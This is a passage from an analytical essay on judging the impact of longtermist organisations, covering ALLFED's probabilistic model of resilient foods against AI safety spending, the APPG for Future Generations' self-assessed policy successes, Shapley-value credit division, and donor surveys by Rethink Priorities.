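An advantage of numerical models is that their makers must put a number on every link they include. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people if smoke from a nuclear war, or a huge volcanic eruption, blocked the sun for years. Its "resilient" or "alternative" foods include mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that digest natural gas. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (David Denkenberger, November 2018) compares spending on these foods with spending on research to prevent an AI catastrophe. It uses Guesstimate, Gooen's spreadsheet-like tool, which accepts a range in place of a single number.

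The food half of the model, slightly simplified, multiplies four things: the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the number of years for which preparations stay useful, the share of humanity's long-term potential that the catastrophe would destroy, and the share of that loss that the preparations would prevent. It then divides the result by the cost. Denkenberger did this separately for a full-scale nuclear war and for lesser disasters that cut the world's harvests by about 10%. He also took off a few per cent for moral hazard, here the danger that governments keep larger nuclear arsenals because they know there is a backup plan for food.

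Several of the numbers came from a survey that Denkenberger sent to 31 researchers who study global catastrophes. He got seven replies, including his own. On average, the respondents thought a nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 17%, and that spending about $100 million on preparation would prevent 17% of that loss. For the lesser disasters, the averages were 5% and 25%.

The AI half also starts with money and ends with a lower risk. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account, in which an extra AI safety researcher costs about $6 million over a career and eventually brings the field 2.3 researchers, counting the first. The paper assumes the field will have about 500 researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive, and doubling the field's work would avert about 3% of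 the bad outcomes.

Each of these inputs is a range. The computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this with new values. The table shows two invented draws for nuclear war, with values from the ranges in the 2022 paper's survey-based version. Those ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The last two rows are in millionths of humanity's long-term potential saved per $1 million spent.

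| Input | Range | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.006% to 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Years for which preparations stay useful | 5 to 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of long-term potential lost in the war | 1% to 90% | 30% | 5% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 3% to 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Cost | $26 million to $190 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| **Result for food** | | 60 | 1 |
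| **Result for AI safety, from its own draw** | 0.02 to 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

Food comes out ahead by a factor of 120 in the first draw and behind by a factor of five in the second. The 2022 paper used up to 32,000 draws, and a reported confidence of 95% means that food came out ahead in 95% of them. The modellers chose the ranges from which the values were drawn, and more draws would not correct ranges that are too optimistic.

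In his 2018 summary, Denkenberger was about 95% confident that the next dollar would do more good if spent on food than on AI safety, although he gave about 90% in his results section. He was only about 60% confident for the 100 millionth dollar, because he assumed diminishing returns, with a dollar's value inversely proportional to the total already spent. Under that assumption, a dollar spent after the first million is worth 100 times as much as one spent after the first hundred million, so food's average advantage fell from about 300 times to about 3 times.

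These figures also appeared in appeals for support. ALLFED linked to the model in its 2020 highlights, next to the claim that its work offered the highest marginal expected value for improving the long-term future.

### Why other versions gave different answers

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put his own numbers into the same model. Sempere did the same in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), a wider review of groups that work to protect the long-term future.

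| Version | Confidence that food wins: next dollar | Confidence that food wins: at $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Denkenberger, 2018 | about 95% | about 60% |
| Sandberg, 2018 | about 100% | about 80% |
| Sempere, 2021 | about 50% | about 15% |
| Survey-based version, 2022 | about 98% | about 84% |
| Sandberg, 2022 | about 99% | about 93% |

Sandberg's average result in 2018 was close to Denkenberger's, but his confidence was higher because his ranges were narrower, so fewer draws favoured AI safety. In the 2022 inputs, Sandberg put the loss from a nuclear war at 5% to 10% of humanity's potential, while the survey-based range was 1% to 90%. The top of his final range for food was about 30 times the bottom, compared with about 1,000 times in the other version. He had no extra data on how a nuclear war would affect the distant future, so anyone who finds 5% to 10% too precise has reason to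 distrust the 99% figure.

The two men also disagreed about lesser disasters. In the 2022 paper, the survey's average estimate of the loss from a 10% fall in harvests was 13% of humanity's long-term potential, over 400 times Sandberg's estimate of 0.03%. Both versions still favour food, but they have very different implications for a donor deciding whether to prepare for crop failures or for nuclear winter.

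Sempere disagreed "pretty heavily" with some of the inputs, and singled out the probability of cost overruns and how much ALLFED's work would help if governments used it. Denkenberger had earlier told a critic that someone 100 times less optimistic about food would still be about 60% confident in the next dollar. Sempere's inputs must together have been more than 100 times less favourable to bring that figure down to 50%. Three inputs that are each five times less favourable would be enough (5^3 = 125), and a factor of five is an ordinary disagreement for quantities this uncertain.

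Sempere endorsed the 50% but thought the 15% was too low. It is unclear from his wording whether the 15% is for the last dollar of the $100 million or for the whole sum, for which Denkenberger had reported about 80%. Either way, the assumption about diminishing returns links the 50% and the 15%, so if he accepted only the 50%, he should probably have changed that assumption too. Exposing such conflicts is a good use for a model, because someone with only a general impression of ALLFED would never have noticed this one. Sempere thought the 95% untrustworthy but appreciated having a model to disagree with, and he still found the case for some organisation working on the problem relatively solid.

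Another reader of the 2018 post objected to the top of the range for the probability of nuclear war, 7% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting through 72 years without a nuclear war would be about 0.5% (0.93 to the power of 72). Denkenberger agreed that the decades without nuclear war should count against the highest values, and the 2022 version takes them into account.

However, Denkenberger and colleagues raised other inputs. The survey's average loss from a nuclear war rose from 17% to 42%, although the number of replies grew only from seven to about eight. Two of those replies came from the paper's own authors. Even if the eighth person had answered 100%, a simple average would have risen to only about 27%. The rest of the increase must come from changed answers or from the paper's change in method, which was to use the answers directly instead of fitting smooth curves to them. An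 input that can more than double in this way is a weak basis for 98% confidence.

Denkenberger and colleagues call the result robust because reversing it meant moving the three to five most important inputs to their pessimistic ends at once. If three inputs were independent and each had a 5% chance of being that low, the chance of all three being that low would be 1 in 8,000. But several of the inputs come from the same handful of people, who may be too hopeful about all of them. Denkenberger and colleagues also warn that nobody can predict civilisation's long-run course well, and that this significantly reduces their overall confidence. Their 98% confidence therefore applies only if the model is right.

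In May 2023 The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published several reviews of the paper with a summary by Taylor (2023), *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, and the authors replied. A donor using the model in 2026 would want new numbers for the AI half, because AI and the field of AI safety have changed a great deal since 2022.

### Where the policy steps went

Before a catastrophe, ALLFED can mostly do research, planning and persuasion. Its foods will feed few people unless governments or companies know about them and produce them in time. Yet the model has no input for whether an official reads a paper or a ministry adopts a plan. The researchers in the survey had to account for all of that in a single guess about how much of the loss $100 million would prevent.

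By the survey's estimates, ALLFED's existing work, mostly papers and workshops, would already prevent 4% of the long-term loss from a nuclear war and 5% of the loss from the lesser disasters. Aaron Gertler, commenting on Denkenberger's post, asked how this was possible. Denkenberger replied that the averages were a little high and suggested several routes. After a catastrophe, governments might search the web and find ALLFED's papers. Journalists who knew the group might run hopeful stories, or the message might spread on social media. People with some influence in the American, British and Indian governments might pass it upwards. Governments might also already have made secret plans.

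Any of these could happen, but Denkenberger gave no probability for any of them, and the last would leave no public trace. In most of his routes, officials first look for the research after sunlight has been blocked, so nobody can test those routes beforehand.

A single guess also doesn't show what the group should do next. Suppose the 17% stands for three steps: governments know about the foods in time, they decide to act, and production then prevents much of the damage. With values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 the product is 17.5%, and with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95 it is 17.1%. In the first case, telling more governments about the foods could nearly double the benefit. In the second, almost every government already knows, so the money should go into getting them to commit to acting. The 2022 paper recommends in a footnote preparing first to reach the right people through mass and social media in a catastrophe,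 because that would be cheap and very valuable. This advice may be right, but a reader cannot test it by changing a number in the paper's model.

### What a checkable model contains

A hypothetical group wants one government to adopt a plan for feeding its people without sunlight. Its model could look like this, with each probability conditional on the steps above it.

| Step | Probability | Evidence for the number | When it can fail |
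|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry responsible for emergency food asks for a briefing | 60% | Replies to the group's earlier approaches | End of 2027 |
| The ministry publishes a plan that includes a food grown without sunlight | 20% | How often it has adopted outside proposals on emergencies | End of 2029 |
| The ministry tests the plan in an exercise | 40% | The share of its other emergency plans it has tested | End of 2031 |
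| The government follows the plan in a catastrophe | 50% | What it did with its plans in past emergencies | Only in a catastrophe |
| It would not have had such a plan without the group | 50% | Interviews with officials, and what similar countries did | No fixed date |

The product is 1.2%, or about 1 in 83. To estimate the benefit, the group would still need ALLFED's inputs for the chance of a catastrophe and the damage that the food would prevent. The invented percentages are no better founded than a survey answer, but a critic can challenge each one separately. For example, a former civil servant with no knowledge of mushrooms could judge whether 20% is reasonable for the second step.

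The evidence column should include the weaknesses of the evidence. A reader learns much more from "eight replies, two of them from the authors" than from "expert survey", and Denkenberger and colleagues deserve credit for disclosing this about their survey.

The group should also list assumptions that do not belong to any one step, such as diminishing returns, which accounts for the whole difference between 95% and 60% in Denkenberger's first version. It should also state whether it assumes the inputs are correlated. A war bad enough to ruin most of humanity's future would probably also wreck the ports and factories needed to produce and distribute the new foods. If the model samples the damage and the effectiveness of the food independently, it will often combine the worst wars with the most successful relief, and the average benefit will be too high.

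The dates matter because most of the inputs in a model like ALLFED's concern events that may not happen for decades. If the ministry has not asked for a briefing by the end of 2027, the hypothetical group and its donors will have learned something. Some real plans can be partly checked in this way. SI, a group interested in long-term governance, listed the openings it saw in a United Nations reform programme (SI 2022), including a Global Digital Compact, a Declaration on Future Generations and a Summit of the Future in 2023. The summit took place a year late, in September 2024, and member states adopted the compact and the declaration there. Outsiders can therefore check that the openings were real. To test the group's own influence, they would need a narrower forecast, for example that a passage it had proposed would appear in the final declaration.

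One failed forecast proves little, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen. But if a group makes 20 independent forecasts at 20% each, it should expect about four successes, and the chance of none is about 1% (0.8 to the power of 20). A small organisation may need many years to attempt 20 policy changes. It can reach 20 forecasts sooner by also forecasting earlier steps, such as requests for briefings, or by pooling its forecasts with those of similar groups.

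## Organisations' own records of their influence

A forecast helps donors only if someone later compares it with what happened. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, one of the smallest organisations in the field, has published enough to make this comparison possible: a 2019 theory of change, a list of dated targets, two impact reports, and a review of its claimed successes about five years on.

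### The first fifteen months

Students and volunteers ran the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) on Future Generations until March 2019, when Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon became its secretariat. The group then listed 23 MPs and peers as members, but few of them came to its events. *APPG on Future Generations impact report* (weeatquince, 2020), which Hilton posted under that username, summed up the 2019 theory of change in one line: research policy, grow the group, run campaigns, and policy will change through parliamentarians. A slightly longer version named two kinds of change, better long-term policymaking and better policies on catastrophic risks, and drew a single arrow from them to a better future for all. Hilton left readers to judge whether those changes would lead to that future.

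The work cost about £38,000 for 15 months. Hilton received £29,250 for four days a week and Baylon £7,300 for one day a week, and the rest went on expenses such as travel and events. Both could have earned more elsewhere, and Hilton put the cost at about £80,000 including their lost earnings. A donor copying the group in another country should probably budget for the higher figure.

Hilton expected policy changes to take years or even decades, so he looked for three earlier signs. "Traction" meant any success the group had worked for, such as press coverage or an endorsement it had requested. An "independent indicator" was a success it had not worked for, such as someone unexpectedly taking up one of its ideas. A "baseline change" was a shift in background conditions, such as politicians talking about a subject 20% more than before.

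By April 2020 the group had 75 members, and more than 50 parliamentarians came to its annual meeting, up from eight the year before. It helped to draft a bill to create a UK commissioner for future generations. Twenty peers spoke for the bill in a Lords debate, but the government declined to support it as it stood. Much of the credit belongs to the group's co-chair, Lord Bird, whose office ran the campaign jointly with the secretariat and organised some of the publicity alone.

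The other two signs were harder to interpret. The Labour Party promised a future generations bill in its 2019 manifesto, and Hilton thought the group had probably contributed but could not show it. He also found that parliamentarians were using the phrase "future generations" 40% more, after adjusting for the total amount of debate, which he estimated from the frequency of the word "and". Some of the increase came from debates on the bill the group had helped to write, which Hilton had not managed to separate out, so the figure partly double-counted the campaign's traction.

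For most of the period the group had no policy success to report. Then, as Hilton was finishing the report, the House of Lords agreed to set up a one-year committee on how the country assesses and manages risk. The group had asked for this together with Martin Rees and 16 other members. The committee was one of only three of its kind that year and could demand papers from the government. Hilton complained that the late news had moved the group from "having almost no impact" to "having some impact".

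He thought the inquiry would probably not have happened otherwise, because others were focusing on pandemics and nobody else was calling for a general look at risk management. He also acknowledged that the group might have been lucky. Covid had just given every peer a reason to worry about disasters, and a request that succeeded in 2020 might have failed in 2019, when Brexit took up most of Parliament's attention. The assessment of 15 months of work had changed because of one decision by a body the group did not control.

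### Scoring two policy successes

In August 2020 the secretariat set out what it expected to achieve next in the APPG for Future Generations' *Future Generations Strategy 2020-21* (2020). The strategy has a fuller diagram, adds a route to policy through partner organisations such as CSER, and lists more than two dozen targets, most of them with dates. One target was to cause at least one directly attributable policy change by November 2021, and another was to have the Scottish National Party (SNP) consider a future generations bill. One heading is dated August 2021, so someone may have edited the document later, but a plan like this is still much better evidence than a success that nobody had mentioned beforehand.

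Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*, compared the group's results with its targets. Natasha Brian had joined as a junior member of staff, and costs had risen to £63,500 for 13 months. The group had aimed to meet 80% of its targets but met 59%. It had recruited 7.5% of all MPs and peers, short of its 10% target, and had not finished its inquiry into long-term policymaking. But Brian and Hilton counted both targets for policy change as met, and gave each success three scores.

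The impact score is low, medium or high, and measures how far the change moves an organisation towards its own long-term policy goals. A "high" need not mean a large reduction in existential risk, because the score does not measure whether those goals are good. The other two scores are the attribution share, which reflects the work the organisation did, and the counterfactual share, which reflects the difference it made.

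The larger success was a government promise in March 2021 to "review our approach to risk assessment". Hilton and Baylon had written a paper recommending changes to how Britain assesses risk. The Cabinet Office promised a review in a private email in November 2020, and the Deputy National Security Adviser later wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the strategy that contained the public promise. Brian and Hilton scored the impact as high, with 85% attribution and a 67% counterfactual share. They also cited attendance at the paper's launch, but the launch was in February 2021 and cannot have prompted the November email. Officials may have seen a draft of the paper before then.

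The 67% would have been higher if the paper had met more resistance. Before writing it, the secretariat would have put the chance of the change happening anyway below 10%. The paper then succeeded so easily that Brian and Hilton suspected the government had already planned something similar, and they raised their estimate to a third. This adjustment is sensible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the government already planned the review, and that the paper had a 90% chance of apparent success if so and a 20% chance if not. After an apparent success, the chance that the government had already planned the review is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one third.

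An easy success is awkward for any policy group, because it is partly evidence that the change would have happened without the group. Brian and Hilton advised other campaigners to push for changes that will happen if someone pushes for them, and added that there is no benefit in pushing for things that will happen anyway. The two cases look much the same from outside.

In Scotland, the group helped one of its vice-chairs, the SNP MP Philippa Whitford, draft a resolution for a future generations bill. Her party's conference passed the resolution in November 2020. The party's 2021 Scottish election manifesto included the content under a different title. A Green minister in the new government took responsibility for appointing a Future Generations Commissioner. Brian and Hilton rated the impact as medium and gave the group 95% for both attribution and the counterfactual share, because they knew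 of no other organisation making the case for future generations.

Both percentages seem too high. The 95% attribution includes Whitford's own work, and she had said she wanted a Scottish bill before the secretariat started helping her. A donor pays for the secretariat, whose share of the credit must be smaller than 95%. The commissioner was part of a Green minister's brief, and the Green Party of England and Wales, a separate party, had already promised a future generations bill in 2019. The Scottish Greens could well have had the idea without Whitford's resolution.

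Brian and Hilton were more cautious about claiming credit for other developments. In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General proposed an envoy for future generations and a Summit of the Future. The secretariat had spoken to UN staff that June, but rated its role as negligible because it thought the proposals would have appeared anyway. It called its role in Britain's planned resilience strategy unclear, even though a minister's speech had echoed ideas from a report that Hilton had contributed to.

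### What remained by 2025

Hilton returned to these claims in December 2025, when he was leaving the project for good. *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025) found that the British government had made incremental improvements. The Lords committee had produced a substantial report, the UK Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, and the government had responded positively to many of its suggestions.

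The clearest progress was in identifying risks. Hilton could not read the confidential National Security Risk Assessment, so he judged it by the public version, the National Risk Register. The register had become more detailed and relied less on "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which he considered misleading. The UK government now looked five years ahead for some risks, instead of two. The register still left out very unlikely disasters such as a supervolcanic eruption. It also left out AI risk, but the government discusses AI in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a separate document on slower-moving dangers.

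Other recommendations had led to less. The Cabinet Office had a new Head of Resilience, but the post had no statutory powers. In 2023 ministers had promised to open the risk assessment to challenge from outside experts, and Hilton saw no evidence that they had done so. A later government made a similar promise in July 2025. Hilton also found no public change to the spending rules that discourage long-term investment in resilience. The UK Government's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) describes extensive reforms to the risk assessment but adds that they must go further.

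Scotland had moved more slowly. Respondents to a government consultation in 2023 liked the idea of a duty on public bodies to think long term but disagreed about the need for a commissioner. The government also proposed adding wellbeing "now and in the future" to its national performance framework, which would influence officials without binding them. Sarah Boyack, an opposition member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced her own bill, which Hilton thought unlikely to pass before the 2026 election.

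He changed the scores accordingly.

| Claimed success | Impact | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of risk assessment, scored in 2021 | High | 85% | 67% |
| Review and Lords committee together, scored in 2025 | Medium (?) | 50% | 67% |
| Scottish plans, scored in 2021 | Medium | 95% | 95% |
| Scottish plans, scored in 2025 | Low | 45% | 95% |

The British rows are not quite comparable. The Lords committee had no scores of its own in 2020, and in 2025 Hilton combined it with the review of risk assessment. The scores therefore don't show how much of the fall from 85% to 50% comes from a change of mind and how much from adding the committee. Hilton added the question mark after "medium" because much of the relevant activity is secret.

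The group's attribution share for Scotland fell because other organisations had kept up the pressure since 2021. If the group did 95 of the 100 units of work completed by 2021 and none afterwards, a 45% share in 2025 implies a total of about 211 units, 116 of them done by others. An attribution share therefore needs a date. An organisation that reports its share soon after a government makes a promise will usually get a higher figure than it would later, since most of the work of carrying out the promise is still to come.

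Hilton left the Scottish counterfactual share at 95%, which is harder to defend. If other organisations cared enough to campaign for four years, one of them might well have started campaigning without the group. The figure also still refers to a plan for a commissioner, as Scotland had not appointed one.

The new scores also change the cost per success. In 2021 Brian and Hilton estimated one major policy success for every £35,000, which is roughly the £101,500 spent over the two reporting periods divided by three. The 2025 review counts the British successes as one, which leaves two. Their counterfactual shares (0.67 and 0.95) add up to 1.62 successes that would not otherwise have happened, at about £63,000 each. One of the two now has a low impact score. £63,000 still looks cheap for a change in government policy, but the figure excludes everything donors gave the group after June 2021.

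The group's later years were difficult. After failing to raise enough money to expand, Hilton cut his time to one day a week in early 2021. Brian resigned in March 2022, and Baylon took over full time late that year. The work moved towards her specialities of defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. The group counts as a success a cross-party union on strategic foresight founded in the Ukrainian parliament in May 2022, but Hilton did not score it because he had not worked on it. He thought he should have warned funders more clearly, since some may have been paying for work that did not match their interests.

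In early 2024 Baylon had to leave for a family emergency and had no money to hire cover. The group lost its registration that March. She began to revive it in mid-2025, and it registered again and resumed its events that November. The inquiry into long-term policymaking, which had heard from a former head of the civil service and a Nobel laureate, was still unpublished. The secretariat roughly estimated that the inquiry had taken 20% of staff time in the first reporting period and 10% in the second, not counting its events. Applying those percentages to total costs gives about £14,000.

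Brian and Hilton had warned in 2021 that their run of successes might not last, and it didn't. Hilton had also feared that everything the group achieved would fade once it stopped pushing, and was relieved to find in the review that organisations such as CLTR had done the follow-up. That follow-up lowered the group's share of the credit but probably saved much of what it had started.

### Dividing the credit

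Attribution shares measure effort, and an organisation can work hard without making a difference. Counterfactual shares measure the difference each organisation made, but they can add up to far more or less than 100%. If three organisations were all necessary for a policy, each has a share of 100% and the total is 300%. If either of two think tanks would have been enough, each has a share of zero, even though there would have been no policy if neither had worked on it.

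The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids both results. If the organisations join the effort one at a time, each receives credit for whatever changes when it joins. An organisation's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining.

Credit for a policy can be divided by counting the orders of joining in which each organisation's arrival makes the policy happen. If three organisations are all necessary, the policy happens only when the last one joins. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. If either of two think tanks is enough, the policy happens when the first one joins. Each is first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half.

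In general, for n organisations, the value for organisation i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other organisations, including the empty group. |S| is the number of organisations in S, and v(S) is what they would achieve by themselves. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

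The method can divide credit unequally. For example, a policy might need a parliamentary group and a proposal from at least one of two think tanks. The group completes that combination in the four of six possible joining orders where it does not join first, while each think tank completes it in only one.

| Case | Counterfactual shares | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Three organisations, all necessary | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
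| Two organisations, either sufficient | 0%, 0% | 1/2, 1/2 |
| One necessary, plus either of two others | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, so donors who use them cannot pay for the same policy three times. But calculating them requires estimating what every possible combination of organisations would have achieved. Three organisations have eight combinations, counting the empty one, and ten have 1,024. The values also depend on who counts as a participant. If the minister's consent was necessary too, the share of each of the three necessary organisations in the first case drops from a third to a quarter. Hilton's attribution share counts only the work of outsiders, so it excludes officials.

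Shapley values are also a poor way to decide on the next grant. If an existing think tank would succeed anyway, a donor who pays for another gets nothing for the money, even though the newcomer would later receive half the credit under the formula. The counterfactual share is the right measure for that decision, as long as the donor knows what other donors will do. If two donors each withdraw because they expect the other to pay, both think tanks close.

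### The five-year horizon

Founders Pledge partly credits CLTR for the longer horizon of the National Security Risk Assessment, and weeatquince points out that the parliamentary group's report had also raised the issue. Credit is therefore hard to divide in practice, and supporters of both organisations could cite the change when appealing for money.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience itself presents the change as part of the government's overhaul and takes no credit for it. It also notes, as Hilton does, that the longer horizon applies only to some risks. The charity's profile leaves out that qualification, so donors who read only the profile would think the change was larger than it was.

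The Royal Academy of Engineering also contributed, as the government commissioned it in 2021 to study the government's methods. The academy's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* examined the 2019 version of the assessment, when the public register covered the next two years. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* announced the new register as the sequel to this review, which one of the university's engineers had led. The principles it lists concern matters such as scenarios and links between risks, so the review may have had little to do with how far ahead the register looks. Brian and Hilton had counted the commissioning of the academy as a sign of their influence. If they were right and the review was also necessary for the reforms, they and the academy can each claim 100% of the credit.

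Even the group's paper is hard to attribute to one organisation. Hilton and Baylon wrote it as research affiliates of CSER, with money from a separate grant, and launched it through the parliamentary group. Hilton was also a contributing author of *Future Proof*, a 2021 report whose ideas became the basis for much of CLTR's campaigning on resilience. So three organisations could each accurately include Hilton's work in their records.

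It is not clear that anyone has double-counted. Hilton's original attribution of 85% left very little credit for CLTR and the academy, but the revised figure of 50% leaves room for both. A funder could check by asking each organisation what share of the same change it attributes to itself, without showing it the others' answers. If the shares added up to more than 100%, at least one of them would be too high.

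To estimate the organisations' effect, the funder would need to ask different questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government had a 20% chance of lengthening the horizon if left alone, a 60% chance if either CLTR or the parliamentary group pressed for it, and an 80% chance if both did. Whichever joined first would add 40 percentage points and the other would add 20, so each has a Shapley value of 30 points, the average of the two. Together they are credited with 60 points, and the remaining 20 are the chance that the government would have acted without them.

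### Other organisations' reports

Convergence Analysis's review of 2024, its first full year with a nine-person team, is more typical of the annual reports that donors receive. The organisation spent about $950,000 that year and published 20 articles on AI. The review's other totals include more than 300 pages of research on AI governance, 23 podcast episodes and 184,000 views on TikTok. These totals measure output or, at best, attention. The organisation also held a conference on the economic effects of advanced AI for 25 economists, forecasters and policy experts, which would matter more than the page count under Dafoe's field-building model.

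Convergence's review claims two main outcomes in regulation. One is that its advice to the US Bureau of Industry and Security directly informed a proposed rule requiring AI developers to report on powerful models. Elsewhere in the review, Convergence makes the much weaker claim that it was consulted on the rule, which fits the dates better. The bureau published its proposal in September 2024, and Convergence published the report that it credits with the influence in October, so the finished report could not have affected the proposal, though earlier conversations could have. In January 2025, before the review came out, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule.

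The other claim concerns the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which Convergence says incorporated its recommendations and some of its language. Anyone with both texts can check for this overlap. However, the code was still a draft when Convergence published the review in March 2025. A follow-up would need to check whether the passages remained in the final version, published that July, and whether other groups had made the same suggestions.

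Convergence also discloses a failure. It worked with researchers from three American think tanks on a proposal for a registry of AI chips. The proposal reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2024 but was "ultimately tabled", which in American usage means set aside. Convergence also reports in the review that it raised $800,000 in 2024, less than it spent, and expected to run out of money in June 2025. But it doesn't estimate how much of the credit for its successes it deserves or how likely they were to happen without it, and it doesn't compare the year's results with targets set beforehand.

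Organisations with a more technical product can sometimes point to firmer evidence. SecureBio, an American non-profit, tests whether AI systems can help with dangerous biology, for example by redesigning the proteins of a virus. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that all the leading AI companies have cited its tests in their risk management frameworks or in model cards, the documents that companies publish about new systems. Outsiders can check these citations, which, unlike download counts, show that the companies used the tests. But a company may cite a test without changing its model or safeguards in response. To claim that its tests reduced risk, SecureBio would need a case where a company delayed a release or strengthened a safeguard because of a result.

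Gradient Institute, an Australian group that works on responsible AI, lists government guidance for businesses, influence on government policy, research, and courses on AI as outcomes in its *Impact Report 2025*. By the definitions used here, the research and courses are outputs. The guidance is closer to an outcome, but if the institute wrote it for the government, an evaluator should ask who the government would have hired instead and how the text would have differed.

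weeatquince complains that policy organisations often count meetings and newspaper mentions as impact, or describe their impact too vaguely to check. He wants them to revisit their claims after five and ten years, and wants funders to insist on it. Funders would probably have to. An organisation that cuts its own score from 95% to 45% may look worse to donors than one that never published a score, and Hilton published his cuts when he was leaving the group and no longer needed to raise money for his own post.

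## Surveys and interviews

Hilton judged the parliamentary group's influence himself. He could also ask the people the group had tried to help, since a civil servant knows better than a campaigner whether she opened a report and did anything differently afterwards. Other surveys ask specialists which policy aims are worth pursuing.

### The parliamentary group's survey

In June 2020 the group asked people it had dealt with whether it, or Hilton personally, had had "a positive impact on your work in any way". They could answer yes, possibly or no. weeatquince reports that eighteen said yes. They worked for the British civil service, the government of Gibraltar, CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and various think tanks and charities.

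Hilton did not publish how many people he asked, or how many chose "possibly" or "no", so it is unclear whether the 18 positive replies came from most of those asked or only a small fraction. He did not press hard for replies and thought that others had probably benefited without telling him. He may well be right, but people who got nothing out of the group had even less reason to fill in its form. A single useful introduction would also have been enough to count as a benefit, such as the one the group arranged between CSER and a team in the Cabinet Office. CSER hosted the group's secretariat, so its staff were assessing close colleagues.

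Most respondents worked for research groups and charities, not parliamentary offices. This fits the secretariat's next strategy, which added influencing policy through partner organisations.

### Rethink Priorities' users

Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises donors and charities, surveyed its users more carefully. For its *2019 impact survey*, it wrote to 110 funders and other decision-makers, and 47 replied. Much of its work in 2019 was on animal welfare, but it had also published a series on nuclear weapons.

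Of the 110 people asked, 47 replied, and 27 of those (57%) said the research had changed their beliefs. The share of the whole group whose beliefs changed could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the 63 others had changed theirs, to 82%, if all of them had. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because people who use a group's research are more likely to answer its questions.

The survey also asked about actions, and one person could report several.

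| What changed | All research | Nuclear weapons series |
|---|---|---|
| A donation | 7 | 1 |
| Research by the respondent or their organisation | 13 | 2 |
| A hiring decision | 0 | 0 |
| A decision to start a charity or not | 0 | 0 |
| Something else | 22 | 1 |

The largest category is the vaguest, because respondents either did not specify these changes or did not agree to share them. Rethink Priorities also did not report the size of the seven donations, so readers cannot tell how much money was involved.

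Seventeen people said they had read the nuclear series. Fourteen of them rated it and seven found it very useful, but ten said it had not changed anything they did. Two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute let Rethink Priorities publish their answers. Gregory Lewis found the series very useful but said it had not changed his actions. Max Daniel found it only somewhat useful, but said it had affected research by him or his organisation. An organisation that asked only about usefulness would have misjudged the series' effect on both men. Daniel said he had mainly learned that fairly standard academic methods could produce useful work on such subjects, which is closer to Dafoe's field-building than to an answer about nuclear weapons.

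One of the 13 topics in the questionnaire was a placebo. Rethink Priorities had published nothing on climate change, but five people said they had heard of its work on the topic. It put this down to honest mistakes, and none of the five said the imaginary research had changed their beliefs. But if people were equally likely to claim the nuclear series by mistake, about four of the 17 people counted as readers of the series had not read it. Rethink Priorities' summary also loosely described a quarter of respondents as having read more than half of its work, when they had only said that they had heard of at least seven of the topics.

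A survey that counts respondents also gives them all the same weight. According to Rethink Priorities (2022), the group's most frequent route to impact by 2022 was influencing a single funder, Open Philanthropy. If that funder ignored the research, dozens of satisfied readers elsewhere might not make up for it.

Interviews can give the most important users more attention. Rethink Priorities (2020) reported that 70 of 131 people had completed a second survey, but shared the results only with funders who asked to see them. It also interviewed leaders of organisations it worked with, and found this very valuable for learning which projects had changed behaviour. A year later, after another round of interviews, it tentatively reported that it had helped about half of the interviewees improve at least one important decision. It had not yet produced any relevant work for about a quarter, and had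 failed to be useful to the remaining quarter in the way it had hoped.

Rethink Priorities' successes are more believable because it also admitted failures, especially as some of the interviewees were people it only hoped would use its work. But it did not say how many people it had interviewed, and it promised to keep the details private so that they would speak frankly. As a result, nobody else can check the "important decisions". An independent interviewer could preserve most of the frankness by publishing only totals and anonymous examples. In 2022 Rethink Priorities said it had done more work on assessing its impact but wanted to spend longer on this before publishing its views.

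### Politeness and memory

People tend to be kind to researchers they like or may need again. This politeness should raise the scores of all of a group's projects, so the differences between projects are more trustworthy than the average. In the 2019 survey, respondents reported that Rethink Priorities' research on animal charities' campaigns against companies had influenced ten actions. Its more widely read work on whether invertebrates have feelings had influenced six, a difference that politeness can't easily explain.

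Memory is a harder problem, because even a candid respondent can be wrong. An official who changes her mind over several months will also have talked to colleagues, followed the news and read several reports. A year later she may name the report she remembers best, or the one whose author is interviewing her. She may also give an organisation too little credit. If a colleague read its report and passed on the argument, she will credit the colleague and may say she has never heard of the organisation.

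Before publishing a report, a group could ask officials what they intend to do, then ask them again a few weeks after publication. Officials would not have to recall their earlier opinions from memory, though something other than the report might still have caused any change in their answers.

### CSER's scenario exercises

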